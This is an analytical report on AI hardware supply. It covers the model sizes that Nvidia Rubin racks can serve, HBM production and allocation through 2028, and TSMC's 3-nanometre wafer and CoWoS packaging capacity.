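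The table applies Nesov's memory formula to these figures, with his target of 80 tokens a second per user. Nvidia has not published final specifications for the two-die packages, so their results are calculated from the reported ones. Nesov expects each Rubin Ultra stack to deliver 3.6 to 4 terabytes a second. Model sizes are in trillions of parameters at four bits each.

| System | Packages | HBM (TB) | Full read (ms) | Systems in pipeline | Largest model |
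|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, Oberon | 72 | 20.7 | 15 | 4 | 83 |
| Rubin Ultra, two dies, Oberon | 72 | 27.6 | 12–13 | 4 | 111 |
| Rubin Ultra, two dies, Kyber | 144 | 55.3 | 12–13 | 4 | 221 |
| Rubin Ultra, four dies, 12-high stacks, Kyber | 144 | 110.6 | 12–13 | 4 | 442 |
| Rubin Ultra, four dies, 16-high stacks, Kyber | 144 | 147.5 | 16–18 | 3 | 442 |

The shorter stacks don't lower the limit. They hold a quarter less, but the chips can read a whole stack in a quarter less time, so a pipeline can have four racks instead of three. Cancelling the four-die package halves the limit for Kyber. It should have less effect on the total supply of memory, because both versions have four stacks per die. Nvidia can put the same dies and stacks into twice as many packages, but each scale-up system will contain fewer dies and stacks.

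The figure of 111 trillion parameters assumes a pipeline of four racks, which is possible only if each memory stack delivers at least 3.2 terabytes a second. Nvidia reportedly cut its requirement for the ordinary Rubin's memory by 18%, from 11.7 to 9.6 gigabits a second per connection. A similar cut to the lower end of Nesov's range for Rubin Ultra would leave about 3 terabytes a second, enough for a pipeline of only three racks and a model of 83 trillion parameters.

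### Ordinary Rubin racks in 2027

Nesov's own mid-2026 revision weakens the case for 2029 more than anything that has happened to Kyber since. By his formula, four ordinary Rubin racks can serve a model nearly three times as large as the largest he expects in 2027.

He wrote this before Nvidia lowered the memory speed. Hardwareluxx reports a new speed of 19.2 terabytes a second per package. At that speed, reading a package's 288 gigabytes takes 15 milliseconds instead of 13, and a pass through four racks takes exactly the 37.5 milliseconds that the formula allows. Any further slowdown would reduce the pipeline to three racks and the limit to 62 trillion parameters.

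SemiAnalysis says that such prediction methods usually produce 1.5 to 2 tokens per pass, which is a reason to doubt his figure of three. At 1.5, the formula allows only one rack and 21 trillion parameters, which would seem to rule out the 30-trillion-parameter model.

But the formula reserves half the memory for caches, and a company can divide it differently. The model's weights would take up 15 of the 20.7 terabytes of memory in one Rubin rack. Reading all of that memory takes 15 milliseconds, so even at 1.5 tokens per pass each user could get up to 100 tokens a second. The remaining 5.7 terabytes could hold about 800 conversations of 100,000 tokens each if the caches were as compact as DeepSeek-V3's. A model of this size would probably need larger caches, so the rack would serve fewer users.

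If the model needed eight bits per parameter, its weights would fill almost three quarters of the memory in two racks. One pass would take about 26 milliseconds, so at 1.5 to 2 tokens per pass, users would get at most 58 to 77 tokens a second. That is a little below Nesov's target, but a company could still offer the model at that speed.

Nvidia is also working on faster prediction. In 2026 it introduced a separate rack, the LPX, with 256 chips based on technology licensed from the start-up Groq. Each chip has 500 megabytes of very fast memory on the processor itself, so the whole rack has only about 128 gigabytes, far too little for the weights of a large model. SemiAnalysis suggests using the chips to run a small model that makes the guesses for the large one. If this produces more correct guesses per pass, Nesov's assumption of three tokens becomes more plausible.

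Other companies make racks of a similar size. AMD's Helios has 31 terabytes of HBM, 50% more than the Rubin rack, and Hardwareluxx gives its memory speed as 23.3 terabytes a second per package. The formula allows three of these racks, and therefore a model of 93 trillion parameters. By this measure, a company that can't get Kyber can still serve the next class on 72-package racks.

### How soon enough Rubin racks could run

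Nvidia made its first production shipments of Rubin in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. They brought in nearly $20 billion, compared with $11 billion for Blackwell's first quarter. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* also reports Nvidia's claim that its largest cloud customers put the new systems into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took.

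Quicker installation saves weeks, but a company like OpenAI still has to wait for most of its order. If a complete data centre costs $50 billion per gigawatt, $20 billion would buy about 0.4 gigawatts. Nvidia may have shipped somewhat more than that, because its equipment is only part of the cost, but it had to divide the racks among all its customers. OpenAI alone needed roughly 0.95 gigawatts to serve its users at the end of 2025.

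If the lag from first shipments is one year, enough Rubin racks would be running between August and October 2027. If it is 18 to 21 months, the range that fit the GB200, the date falls between February and July 2028. The later range seems safer, although Rubin's strong start and familiar rack design are reasons to hope for an earlier date. Either way, a company that buys only from Nvidia could have the hardware to serve a 30-trillion-parameter flagship well before 2029. It would still be behind a company that has enough Ironwood chips by mid-2027, but by months rather than two years.

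### The models that need Kyber

A commenter on Nesov's post was much more pessimistic about the Kyber delay. He argued that without a larger rack for Rubin Ultra, OpenAI and others would be unable to compete with Google's and Anthropic's largest models until Feynman, Nvidia's next generation, was widely deployed. The memory calculation doesn't support this for models of 30 trillion parameters. The lack of a larger rack becomes a serious concern above roughly 80 trillion parameters, or 110 trillion once enough two-die Rubin Ultra chips are running in Oberon racks.

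Nesov's model for 2028 is in that range, with 240 trillion parameters and a sparsity of 30. He expected companies to serve it on Kyber racks with four-die packages. Even if Nvidia delivers Kyber, the two-die version could hold only 221 trillion parameters at full speed. A company could instead use ten Oberon racks with Rubin Ultra and accept 40 tokens a second, but a long pipeline loses more time sending data between racks.

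A developer could also train a less sparse model. By Nesov's method, a 2028 model with a sparsity of 8 would have about 75 trillion parameters, which is within the limit for ordinary Rubin racks. He estimates that raising sparsity from 8 to 30 helps about as much as doubling the training compute, though a shortage of training data may reduce the benefit. A company without Kyber could still release a larger model in 2028, but it might need up to twice the training compute to match a rival that can serve the sparser one.

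Feynman may not solve the problem quickly. Nvidia plans the first Feynman chips for 2028, and the largest system would use optical links to join eight Kyber racks, for a total of 1,152 packages. Nvidia has been inconsistent about whether the links inside each rack will be copper or optical. SemiAnalysis expects copper and considers the plan for the large system very likely to change. If Feynman's Kyber racks use the same kind of midplane, the manufacturing problem could delay them too. Nvidia also plans a 72-package Feynman rack in the Oberon design, which would let it sell the new chips on time without solving that problem.

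## High-bandwidth memory: how much can be made by 2028

Nvidia's Rubin racks, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips all need HBM, and SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. SK hynix and Samsung say they have already sold all the HBM they can make in 2027. Yet a gigawatt of Rubin racks would take only about 2% of that year's world output. For a company that wants to deploy a larger flagship model, the size of the shortage matters less than whether the company or its chip supplier reserved memory early enough.

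### How a stack is made

An HBM stack consists of 8 or 12 thin DRAM dies on top of a base die that contains control logic. The stack sits right next to the processor because the two need so many connections. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) puts the number at over 1,000 wires for a stack of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4.

To connect the layers, the factory etches holes through the DRAM wafer and fills them with metal, forming through-silicon vias (TSVs). It then grinds down the wafer until the ends of the vias show and puts tiny metal bumps on both sides. Bonding machines line up the separate dies to within a few thousandths of a millimetre and join them.

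The vias take up space that could have held memory cells. Patel and colleagues compare two SK hynix products and find that ordinary DDR4 memory stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, while HBM3 stores 0.16. So HBM needs about 1.85 times the area per bit before any losses.

Stacking adds losses, because one bad joint can ruin a stack whose dies all work. These losses compound with each joint, as they do with each layer of Kyber's midplane. If 99% of joints are good, 92% of stacks with 8 DRAM layers will work, 89% with 12 and 85% with 16. (Patel and colleagues give 87% for 12 layers.) Real losses are larger, because slight unevenness that is harmless in one layer adds up in a tall stack. Patel and colleagues think manufacturers lose even more on the DRAM wafers themselves, partly because the vias have to carry power all the way up the stack.

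Together, these effects mean that HBM needs roughly three to four times as many wafers per bit as DDR5, the current type of ordinary memory, according to TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026). Estimates by the market researcher TrendForce, reported in the Taiwanese news article *集邦：DRAM供不應求！供應商握HBM定價主導權 估明年合約價倍數上漲* (UDN, 2026), give HBM about 30% of the three companies' DRAM wafers in 2027 but only 13% of the bits. HBM would then need (30/13) ÷ (70/87), or about 2.9, times as many wafers per bit as other DRAM. This is slightly below the TechInsights range, possibly because "other DRAM" includes older products that are less dense than DDR5.

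Micron (2026) told investors that the ratio rises with every generation of HBM. Samsung expects the dies of the next two generations, HBM4E and HBM5, to be larger and to need many more metal layers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung's record $80.4B Q3 profit fails to impress investors*. The number of bits will therefore grow more slowly than the number of wafers.

### Cleanrooms, machines and approval

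The slowest step is building a cleanroom, the dust-free hall where a factory processes wafers. CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* says a new plant takes at least two years to build and equip. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* puts the cost at $15 billion to $20 billion. Micron attributes the slow pace to long construction times, a shortage of skilled workers, permits and the need for more electricity.

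More spending can do little to raise output before 2029. Samsung memory executive Kim Jae-june said the extra investment planned for 2027 will contribute little to production in 2028, according to 이's (2026) report on the company's October results, *삼성전자 "내년 실적 올해 넘는다"…HBM 완판에 2028년까지 공급난 전망*. Micron also raised its spending plans in September, but *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that most of the added construction money is for cleanrooms in late 2028 and beyond. Output in 2028 will come mainly from plants that were already open or under construction in 2026.

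Converting an existing DRAM line to HBM is quicker, since it mainly requires extra machines. Patel and colleagues consider the TSV tools the main bottleneck. In Seoul on 18 November, TrendForce forecast that Samsung's TSV lines will be able to process 280,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027, up from 180,000, and SK hynix's 260,000, up from 200,000 (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). Their combined capacity would rise by 42%.

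Some of the machines used to make HBM come from very few suppliers. In 2025 Hanmi, which had a near monopoly on HBM bonding machines, withdrew its service engineers from SK hynix's plants after SK hynix ordered from a competitor. Patel and colleagues thought SK hynix could have kept shipping its main products for only weeks or months without the engineers. SK hynix placed a small new order with Hanmi, and the engineers returned.

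Yield seems to be a smaller problem for 12-high HBM4 than it was for earlier products. SK hynix says its HBM4 yields are fairly stable, and S&P Global (2026) reports that Micron is increasing production of 12-high HBM4 about twice as fast as it did with 12-high HBM3E. Stacks of 16 layers are harder to make. The industry standard now allows stacks of up to 775 micrometres instead of 720, but manufacturers still have to make each die thinner, and thin dies warp and break more easily.

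Finally, each customer has to test and approve the part for its own chip, a process called qualification. Samsung (2025) was sending HBM4 samples to key customers when it reported its results for the third quarter of 2025. Commercial shipments began in February 2026, according to The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026), and HBM4 made up 60% of Samsung's HBM sales in the third quarter of 2026. So going from samples to first sales took at least three months, and reaching a majority of Samsung's HBM sales took about a year. Approval by one customer doesn't count for the others. In June, Micron (2026) was shipping HBM4 in volume for its lead customer's platform while other customers were still receiving qualification samples.

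### What the manufacturers have announced

The next table summarises the three companies' plans. The figure for Samsung's stacking lines is TrendForce's forecast.

| Manufacturer | HBM4 in 2026 | HBM4E | New capacity | Sold in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | Overtakes HBM3E in the fourth quarter | Samples in the second quarter of 2026 | M15X plant at full capacity by the end of 2026; Yongin Phase 1 in full operation in 2027 | DRAM and HBM through 2029 |
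| Samsung | 60% of HBM sales in the third quarter | Production from the first half of 2027, larger volume in the second | TSV lines for 280,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027 | All HBM for 2027 |
| Micron | In volume for its lead customer by June | Volume production in 2027 | Singapore HBM assembly plant in 2027; Idaho's first wafers in late 2027; more cleanrooms from late 2028 | All HBM for 2026 |

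The plant dates for SK hynix come from the company's own results (SK hynix, 2026). Those for Micron's Singapore and Idaho plants are from September 2025 and may have changed; they come from an investor's notes on a call, *Q4 and Full Year 2025 Earnings Release and Analyst Call* (2025). Nvidia's Rubin Ultra uses HBM4E. Given Samsung's schedule, reported in DonanımHaber's *Samsung’dan da kötü haber* (2026), Nvidia can't count on large quantities of Samsung's HBM4E before the second half of 2027, even if it finishes the chip on time.

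SK hynix's claim to be sold out through 2029, quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026), is based on both signed contracts and demand still under discussion. The signed contracts cover a little over half of the company's total production capacity for 2027 and 2028, which includes ordinary memory.

### How large the shortage is

The most widely quoted estimate is that supply will meet only about 60% of demand by the end of 2027. Maruccia, in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*, applies it to HBM and attributes it to a Nikkei Asia report and unnamed analysts. He adds that manufacturers would have to raise output by 12% a year to close the gap, but the research firm Counterpoint expects them to raise it by only 7.5%.

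These numbers can't all describe HBM. Two years of growth at 12% instead of 7.5% would add less than 9% to output, far too little to close a 40% gap. HBM production is also growing much faster than either rate. The growth figures probably describe memory as a whole, and the 60% might too.

SK hynix similarly says that demand for its HBM is twice what it can deliver, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026), a Romanian article based on Reuters. Customers who fear a shortage often order more than they need, so both estimates may overstate the gap.

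SK hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. Samsung expects a tight market through 2028, and Micron expects gradual improvement that year but can't say when supply will catch up. All three benefit when investors believe the shortage will last. Samsung's shares fell after its October results, probably because its outlook was slightly less bullish than SK hynix's, according to an analyst quoted in Khaleej Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026). The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 are still credible because construction times support them. The forecast for 2030 depends mostly on demand, which SK hynix can't know so far ahead.

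Prices give independent evidence that HBM is scarce. TrendForce expects the average price to rise by 122% in 2027, from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit. In September it had forecast 121%, according to UDN's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%* (2026). Only a small part of the increase comes from a shift towards HBM4, which is more expensive and will grow from 31% of shipments to 51%. If HBM4 stayed at this year's price of about $2.05 and older types stayed at the $1.50 implied by this year's average, the shift would raise the average only to $1.78.

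Higher prices also affect how much HBM the companies make. They usually negotiate HBM prices once a year, so HBM prices rose more slowly in 2026 than prices for ordinary memory. By the first quarter, a wafer of DDR5 server memory brought in more revenue than a wafer of HBM. Without a large increase in HBM prices, the manufacturers would have had a reason to move wafers away from HBM. TrendForce now expects HBM's share of DRAM wafers to grow from 23% this year to nearly 30% in 2027, according to ITHome's *TrendForce 预测：NAND 价格 2027Q2 有望下跌，通用 DRAM 价格仍维持上行* (2026). HBM production can therefore grow by a quarter or more even if total wafer production doesn't, though this would leave fewer wafers for phone and computer memory.

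### The memory in one gigawatt

Suppose a Rubin Oberon rack draws 250 kilowatts, including its share of the networking. One gigawatt of IT power then runs 4,000 racks. Each has 72 packages with 288 gigabytes of HBM:

4,000 × 72 × 288 GB ≈ 83 million GB

At 200 kilowatts per rack, the gigawatt would hold 5,000 racks and 104 million gigabytes.

Analysts usually count memory output in bits, so finding the gigawatt's share of world output requires converting its 83 million gigabytes to bits. At eight bits per byte, that is 664 million gigabits, or 0.66 exabits.

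For world output, ZDNet Korea's *메모리 시장 내년까지 HBM 호황 후 3년 조정기 진입* (2025) reports a TechInsights estimate of 11 exabits in 2024 and a forecast of 105 in 2030. It gives the growth rate as 57% a year, but that would be right for five years of growth, and there are six between 2024 and 2030. The correct rate is about 46%. Applying it to each year gives the following values:

| Year | World output (exabits) | World output (billion GB) | Share for 1 GW of Rubin racks |
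|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 23 | 2.9 | 2.8% |
| 2027 | 34 | 4.2 | 2.0% |
| 2028 | 50 | 6.2 | 1.3% |

These output figures are probably too low. A standard wafer covers about 70,700 square millimetres and could hold roughly 11,300 gigabits at the density of HBM3. At 380,000 wafers a month, Samsung and SK hynix could make about 52 exabits a year before losses. Even if they lost half to defects and idle machines, they would make 26 exabits, and Micron would add more. If so, the true shares for one gigawatt are smaller than those in the table.

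OpenAI needed roughly 0.95 gigawatts to serve its users at the end of 2025. A company that needed three times as much in 2027 would use about 6% of that year's HBM. Google's chips use more memory for the same power. The million TPUs that Anthropic ordered for 2026 would provide "well over" one gigawatt of capacity. If they were all Ironwood chips, they would hold 192 million gigabytes of HBM, nearly 7% of that year's estimated output.

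The price increase hardly matters to such a buyer. The 664 million gigabits for one gigawatt would cost $1.1 billion at the average 2026 price and $2.5 billion at the 2027 price. If the whole gigawatt costs about $50 billion, the increase adds less than 3% to the total.

A world shortage limits how much all buyers can install together, but it doesn't determine when any one of them finishes, because manufacturers don't divide the supply evenly. If they did, and every buyer received memory at 60% of the planned rate, an order planned for 12 months would take 20, and every flagship that depended on such an order would be eight months late. With uneven supply, one buyer can receive everything on schedule while another is delayed by much more than eight months.

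### Who gets the memory

Long-term contracts largely decide this. By June 2026, Micron had signed 16 agreements covering about 20% of its DRAM volume. Those with automotive customers generally run for three years and the others typically for five. The agreements require customers to pay for the agreed quantity whether or not they take it. The largest also set minimum and maximum prices for existing products. S&P Global reports that customers backed the agreements with $22 billion, including about $18 billion in cash deposits that Micron can use freely. The deposits help Micron pay for new plants, and in return the customers get supply that others can't outbid them for.

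SK hynix has contracts with 14 large customers. Samsung has contracts with ten, is negotiating with another ten, and aims to commit 60% to 70% of its capacity through 2030. A company that asks for memory in 2027 will have to compete for the capacity these contracts leave, or persuade a manufacturer to change its plans.

Nvidia has secured memory supply through large purchase commitments. According to Sean, its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to the end of October, mainly because of multi-year memory purchases. TrendForce expects Nvidia to account for 42% of HBM demand in 2027 and Google for 31%. If the estimate of 34 exabits is right, Nvidia's share would be enough for about 21 gigawatts of Rubin racks, and one gigawatt would use about 5% of that share. OpenAI gets its HBM in the racks it buys, so its supply depends on how much HBM Nvidia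 has contracted for and how Nvidia divides the racks among its customers.

Google's share was 22% in 2026. Since total output is also growing, its HBM supply would roughly double in a year, from about 5 exabits to between 10 and 11. This supports the forecast that companies with access to TPUs can deploy larger models early, although Google must divide those chips between its own services, Anthropic and other customers.

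Amazon, AMD and everyone else have to share the remaining 27%. Amazon buys HBM directly from the manufacturers, which Patel and colleagues say lowers its costs. A company that starts designing its own chip now is in a worse position, because it needs both HBM that is qualified for the chip and a supplier that hasn't already committed its output. OpenAI could reduce its dependence on Nvidia by using its own chips, but it would then have to find its own HBM.

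### How the shortage could ease earlier

Chip designers can equip more processors with the same supply of DRAM dies by using shorter stacks. TrendForce expects 8-high HBM4 to overtake 12-high in the second half of 2027. An 8-high stack uses a third fewer DRAM dies, so the same number of dies can equip 50% more processors, but each gigabit costs 10% to 20% more because every stack still needs a base die. If Nvidia made this change to Rubin, a rack would have 13.8 terabytes of memory instead of 20.7, too little to hold the 15 terabytes of weights in a 30-trillion-parameter model.

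Developers can also reduce the memory needed for each model and each user by using four-bit weights and more compact KV caches. Where cache space limits the number of users, halving each user's cache could halve the number of racks a company needs. If deliveries rise steadily, an 18-month build-out would then take about 13 months.

Patel and colleagues doubt that such savings will end the shortage. They think developers fill spare memory with larger models and longer conversations. That seems right for the industry as a whole, but a single company can still use the savings to deploy its next model sooner.

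Manufacturers could also build too much, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, CSIS, 2026) discusses the risk of future overcapacity. Memory companies have gone through repeated booms and collapses, and an analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* says fear of overcapacity still makes the chip industry cautious about expanding. In September 2025, TechInsights expected memory prices to fall by 25% in 2028 as HBM supply grew and competition increased.

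However, recent forecasts of falling prices have been unreliable. Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025) reports that in October 2025 TrendForce expected HBM contract prices to decline in 2026. A year later, TrendForce predicted that they would more than double. New plants are also unlikely to cause a glut before 2029, given how long they take to build.

A fall in demand could ease the shortage sooner. Investors already worry about how AI companies will finance their data centres, and a few cancelled projects could free several exabits of HBM. But customers with take-or-pay contracts would still have to pay for their share, so they would have a strong reason to keep taking deliveries or to resell the memory. Buyers without contracts would gain most, since they could get HBM without having paid a deposit years earlier.

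## TSMC's wafers and packaging: how many chips can be finished

A stack of HBM must be joined to a compute die before it can be used. TSMC makes the dies for Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3, and also packages most of them with HBM. In 2026 it was short of capacity for both jobs. TSMC can expand packaging in about a year, but a new wafer factory takes two to three years to build. Wafers are therefore likely to limit the number of finished chips in 2027 more than packaging does.

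### From bare wafer to finished package

TSMC makes these dies with its 3-nanometre process, N3, on wafers, which are discs of silicon 300 millimetres across. Machines build the circuits layer by layer, printing a pattern for each layer and then etching or filling it. TSMC doesn't usually disclose how long this takes. A common rule of thumb is one to one and a half days per layer, and a chip of this generation has about 80 layers, so a wafer spends roughly three to four months in the factory.

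TSMC then tests the dies, cuts them apart and starts the packaging process, CoWoS, which stands for "chip on wafer on substrate". Machines place the good compute dies and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring. They then mount the interposer on a substrate, a small circuit board that spreads the connections far enough apart to solder. If the package fails its final test, TSMC usually can't recover the working dies and memory inside it.

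Few packages seem to fail. 周 (2026), in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, reports a yield of at least 98% for packages 5.5 times the size of a reticle, the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once. The shortage therefore comes from too few production lines rather than from defective packages.

| Step | Time for one chip | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometre fabrication | About 3 to 4 months | 2 to 3 years to build a factory, then 1 to 2 years to reach full output |
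| CoWoS assembly, mounting on a substrate and final test | About 1 to 2 months | Reportedly 7 to 9 months for machines, plus installation |

The times for one chip are rough industry figures. The factory times come from TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The wait for packaging machines is less certain. Chen (2026) puts it at seven to nine months or more in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives eight months.

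Some accounts mention waits of 52 to 78 weeks for CoWoS assembly. That could be roughly right for a customer with no reserved capacity, who has to wait for TSMC to order machines, install them and qualify the new line. It can't be the time assembly itself takes, because TSMC would then have at least a year's output sitting half-finished in its factories. The figure doesn't appear to come from TSMC, and it shouldn't be added to the schedule of a company that already has an allocation.

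Substrates could cause a separate delay. Ajinomoto, a Japanese company, makes almost all of the film used in their insulating layers, so a shortage would affect every packaging firm at once. There don't seem to be reliable public figures for how many AI chips a film shortage would delay in 2027.

### The rush to 3 nanometres

Phones and PCs used most of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers until 2026, when Nvidia, Google and Amazon all moved their main AI chips to the process. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, SemiAnalysis, March 2026) estimates that AI will take just under 60% of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. On those estimates, AI customers would get about 45% more 3-nanometre wafers in 2027 even if TSMC's output stayed flat, and about 80% more if it grew by a quarter.

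The website Live in the Future cites a much lower TrendForce estimate of 36% for 2026. The two estimates may cover different chips, since Chiam and colleagues include the ordinary processors and network chips in AI servers as well as the accelerators.

New factories will add little in 2027. In October, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026), TSMC gave the following dates for volume production at its new 3-nanometre sites:

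| Site | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, first new factory | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, second new factory | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

TSMC said in April that the Arizona factory would use a 3-nanometre process, although Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) describes it as a 2-nanometre factory. A wafer started in Arizona in August 2027 would become a finished package around the turn of the year, and TSMC would need another year or two to bring the factory to full output. These sites matter for models deployed in 2028 and 2029.

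For 2027, TSMC depends mostly on getting more wafers from its existing factories. It is converting 5-nanometre machines to 3 nanometres and moving some steps to other plants. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run its 3-nanometre lines above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. Phone makers are also moving to the newer 2-nanometre process, which leaves more 3-nanometre wafers for AI.

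### Why TSMC expanded late

The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025. TSMC spent $101 billion from 2023 to 2025 and plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. Part of the most recent increase reflects higher machine prices rather than more machines.

TSMC had reasons to be cautious. It pays for a factory years before it can sell the wafers, and loses money if the factory is half empty. Customers also have an incentive to ask for too much. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said he believed each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". If several chip designers expect to win the same business, their forecasts add up to more chips than anyone will buy. TSMC therefore checks the progress of its customers' data centres to make sure its chips won't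 end up in storage.

TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target, and invests in the next one instead. This long-standing practice made the 3-nanometre shortage worse, and TSMC announced an exception for 3 nanometres only in April 2026. Wei had said in January that cloud companies told him TSMC's chips were limiting them more than power was, in a passage quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*.

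TSMC is now building about 20 factories at once, compared with the usual four or five, according to SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. The article also cites forecasts from Goldman Sachs and UBS that TSMC will spend $85 billion to $90 billion in 2027. Most of that spending can't result in chips before 2029.

### Wafers per gigawatt

Chiam and colleagues suggest that weak phone sales could free wafers for AI sooner. They expected phone makers to use 437,000 of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026. If TSMC moved a quarter of these to AI, it could make about 700,000 more Rubin packages or 1.5 million more Ironwood TPUs.

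At 250 kilowatts per rack, a gigawatt of Rubin racks contains 288,000 packages, so the extra ones would fill:

700,000 ÷ 288,000 ≈ 2.4 GW

At 200 kilowatts per rack, a gigawatt needs 360,000 packages, and the result is 1.9 gigawatts. Either amount is at least twice what OpenAI needed to serve its users at the end of 2025.

The freed wafers would help only if memory were available too. The 700,000 Rubin packages would need about 200 million gigabytes of HBM, or 7% of estimated world output in 2026, and the 1.5 million TPUs would need about 290 million. A vendor with plenty of wafers but little memory would therefore prefer to make a chip like Rubin, which uses less HBM per wafer.

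The estimate also implies that a gigawatt takes about 45,000 wafers. A quarter of the 437,000 wafers is about 109,000, which works out to only 6.4 Rubin packages per wafer. That looks low, because a wafer has room for about 60 dies of the largest printable size, enough for 30 packages if every die worked. Chiam and colleagues may be including the rack's CPUs and network switches, which also use 3-nanometre wafers, but they don't show the calculation. The true number of wafers per gigawatt could be well below 45,000.

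### CoWoS capacity

CoWoS capacity is usually measured in interposer wafers a month. The available figures come from analysts and the trade press, and those for 2027 and 2028 are plans or rumours.

| Date | Wafers a month | Status |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | About 35,000 | Press estimate |
| During 2026 | More than 106,000 | Industry estimate |
| End of 2026 | About 130,000 | Reported plan |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 | Market chatter |
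| 2027 | 227,000 | Reported target |
| 2028 | 260,000 | Reported plan |

The lower 2026 figure and the 2027 target come from Business Standard's *After memory, AI drives up chip costs*, which repeats a report by Tom's Hardware. The plans for the end of 2026 and for 2028 come from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which relies on a Taiwanese news report. Chen calls the figure of at least 200,000 "market chatter", although Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) cites a similar number from the China Times.

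TSMC probably won't reach 200,000 early in the year. In July 2026, its equipment suppliers still didn't know how it would divide its orders among them. Machines ordered in September with an eight-month lead time would arrive in May 2027, and TSMC would then have to install them.

If capacity rises steadily from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers a month during 2027, TSMC can package about 1.98 million wafers that year. The research firm DIGITIMES expects customers to need 2.165 million, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*, so TSMC would fall about 9% short. If capacity instead reaches 227,000 a month by the end of the year, the gap is 1%. But DIGITIMES' forecast already assumes that some customers will go elsewhere, so demand would be higher if TSMC had unlimited capacity.

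Larger packages will use up part of the expansion. An interposer wafer has enough area for at most 14 packages of 5.5 reticles, and in practice it holds fewer because rectangles don't fill a circle. TSMC plans packages of 14 reticles for 2028, and a wafer could hold at most five of those. If many customers moved to the larger size, doubling the number of wafers would not double the number of packages.

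TSMC's customers can also have chips packaged elsewhere. DIGITIMES expects two assembly companies, ASE and Amkor, to process 466,000 wafers in 2027 with methods similar to CoWoS, 5.5 times as many as in 2026. Much of this work will be on server CPUs, including Nvidia's Vera, which would leave TSMC's lines free for accelerators. Intel offers a different method, EMIB, which connects the dies through small pieces of silicon embedded in the substrate. Amazon plans to use it for some Trainium3 chips in the first half of 2027, and Google plans to use it for a future TPU in 2028.

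Intel has not yet shown that it can do this in large volumes. In October, an analyst asked whether TSMC would help customers who had chosen Intel and then ran short, and Wei indicated that it would (Asianet Newsable, *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*). Those customers might still lose months, because a package designed for one method generally needs changes before it can use the other.

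### How allocation affects each vendor

TSMC says it doesn't favour particular customers, but it can't fill all their orders, and the largest have reserved most of the supply. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced wafers and packaging in September. Live in the Future estimates Nvidia's share of CoWoS at more than half through at least 2027. A shortage of 3-nanometre wafers would slow Rubin but wouldn't stop Nvidia's rack sales, because Nvidia can keep selling Blackwell, whose dies use an older process.

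Google gets its TPUs through Broadcom and MediaTek, and DIGITIMES expects them to need 393,000 CoWoS wafers in 2027. DIGITIMES's forecasts imply an average of about ten packages per wafer across TSMC's accelerator customers. At that rate, Broadcom and MediaTek would get roughly 4 million chips. Some will go to customers other than Google, such as other companies that Broadcom designs custom chips for. But even half would be about twice the million TPUs that Anthropic ordered in 2025, so packaging seems unlikely to prevent Google and Anthropic from having enough TPUs for a larger flagship model in 2027.

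AMD can partly avoid the 3-nanometre shortage because its MI400-generation compute dies use 2 nanometres. TSMC expects to more than double its 2-nanometre capacity in 2027, but AMD has to share it with phone makers. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of CoWoS to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall. The bank attributes the shift to demand for processors that run AI agents, so the forecast isn't good evidence that AMD will deliver many more GPU racks. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in October that the company would increase supply substantially in 2027 but could still use more, according to Money Morning's *The Chip Shortage Just Got a 2027 Date Stamp*.

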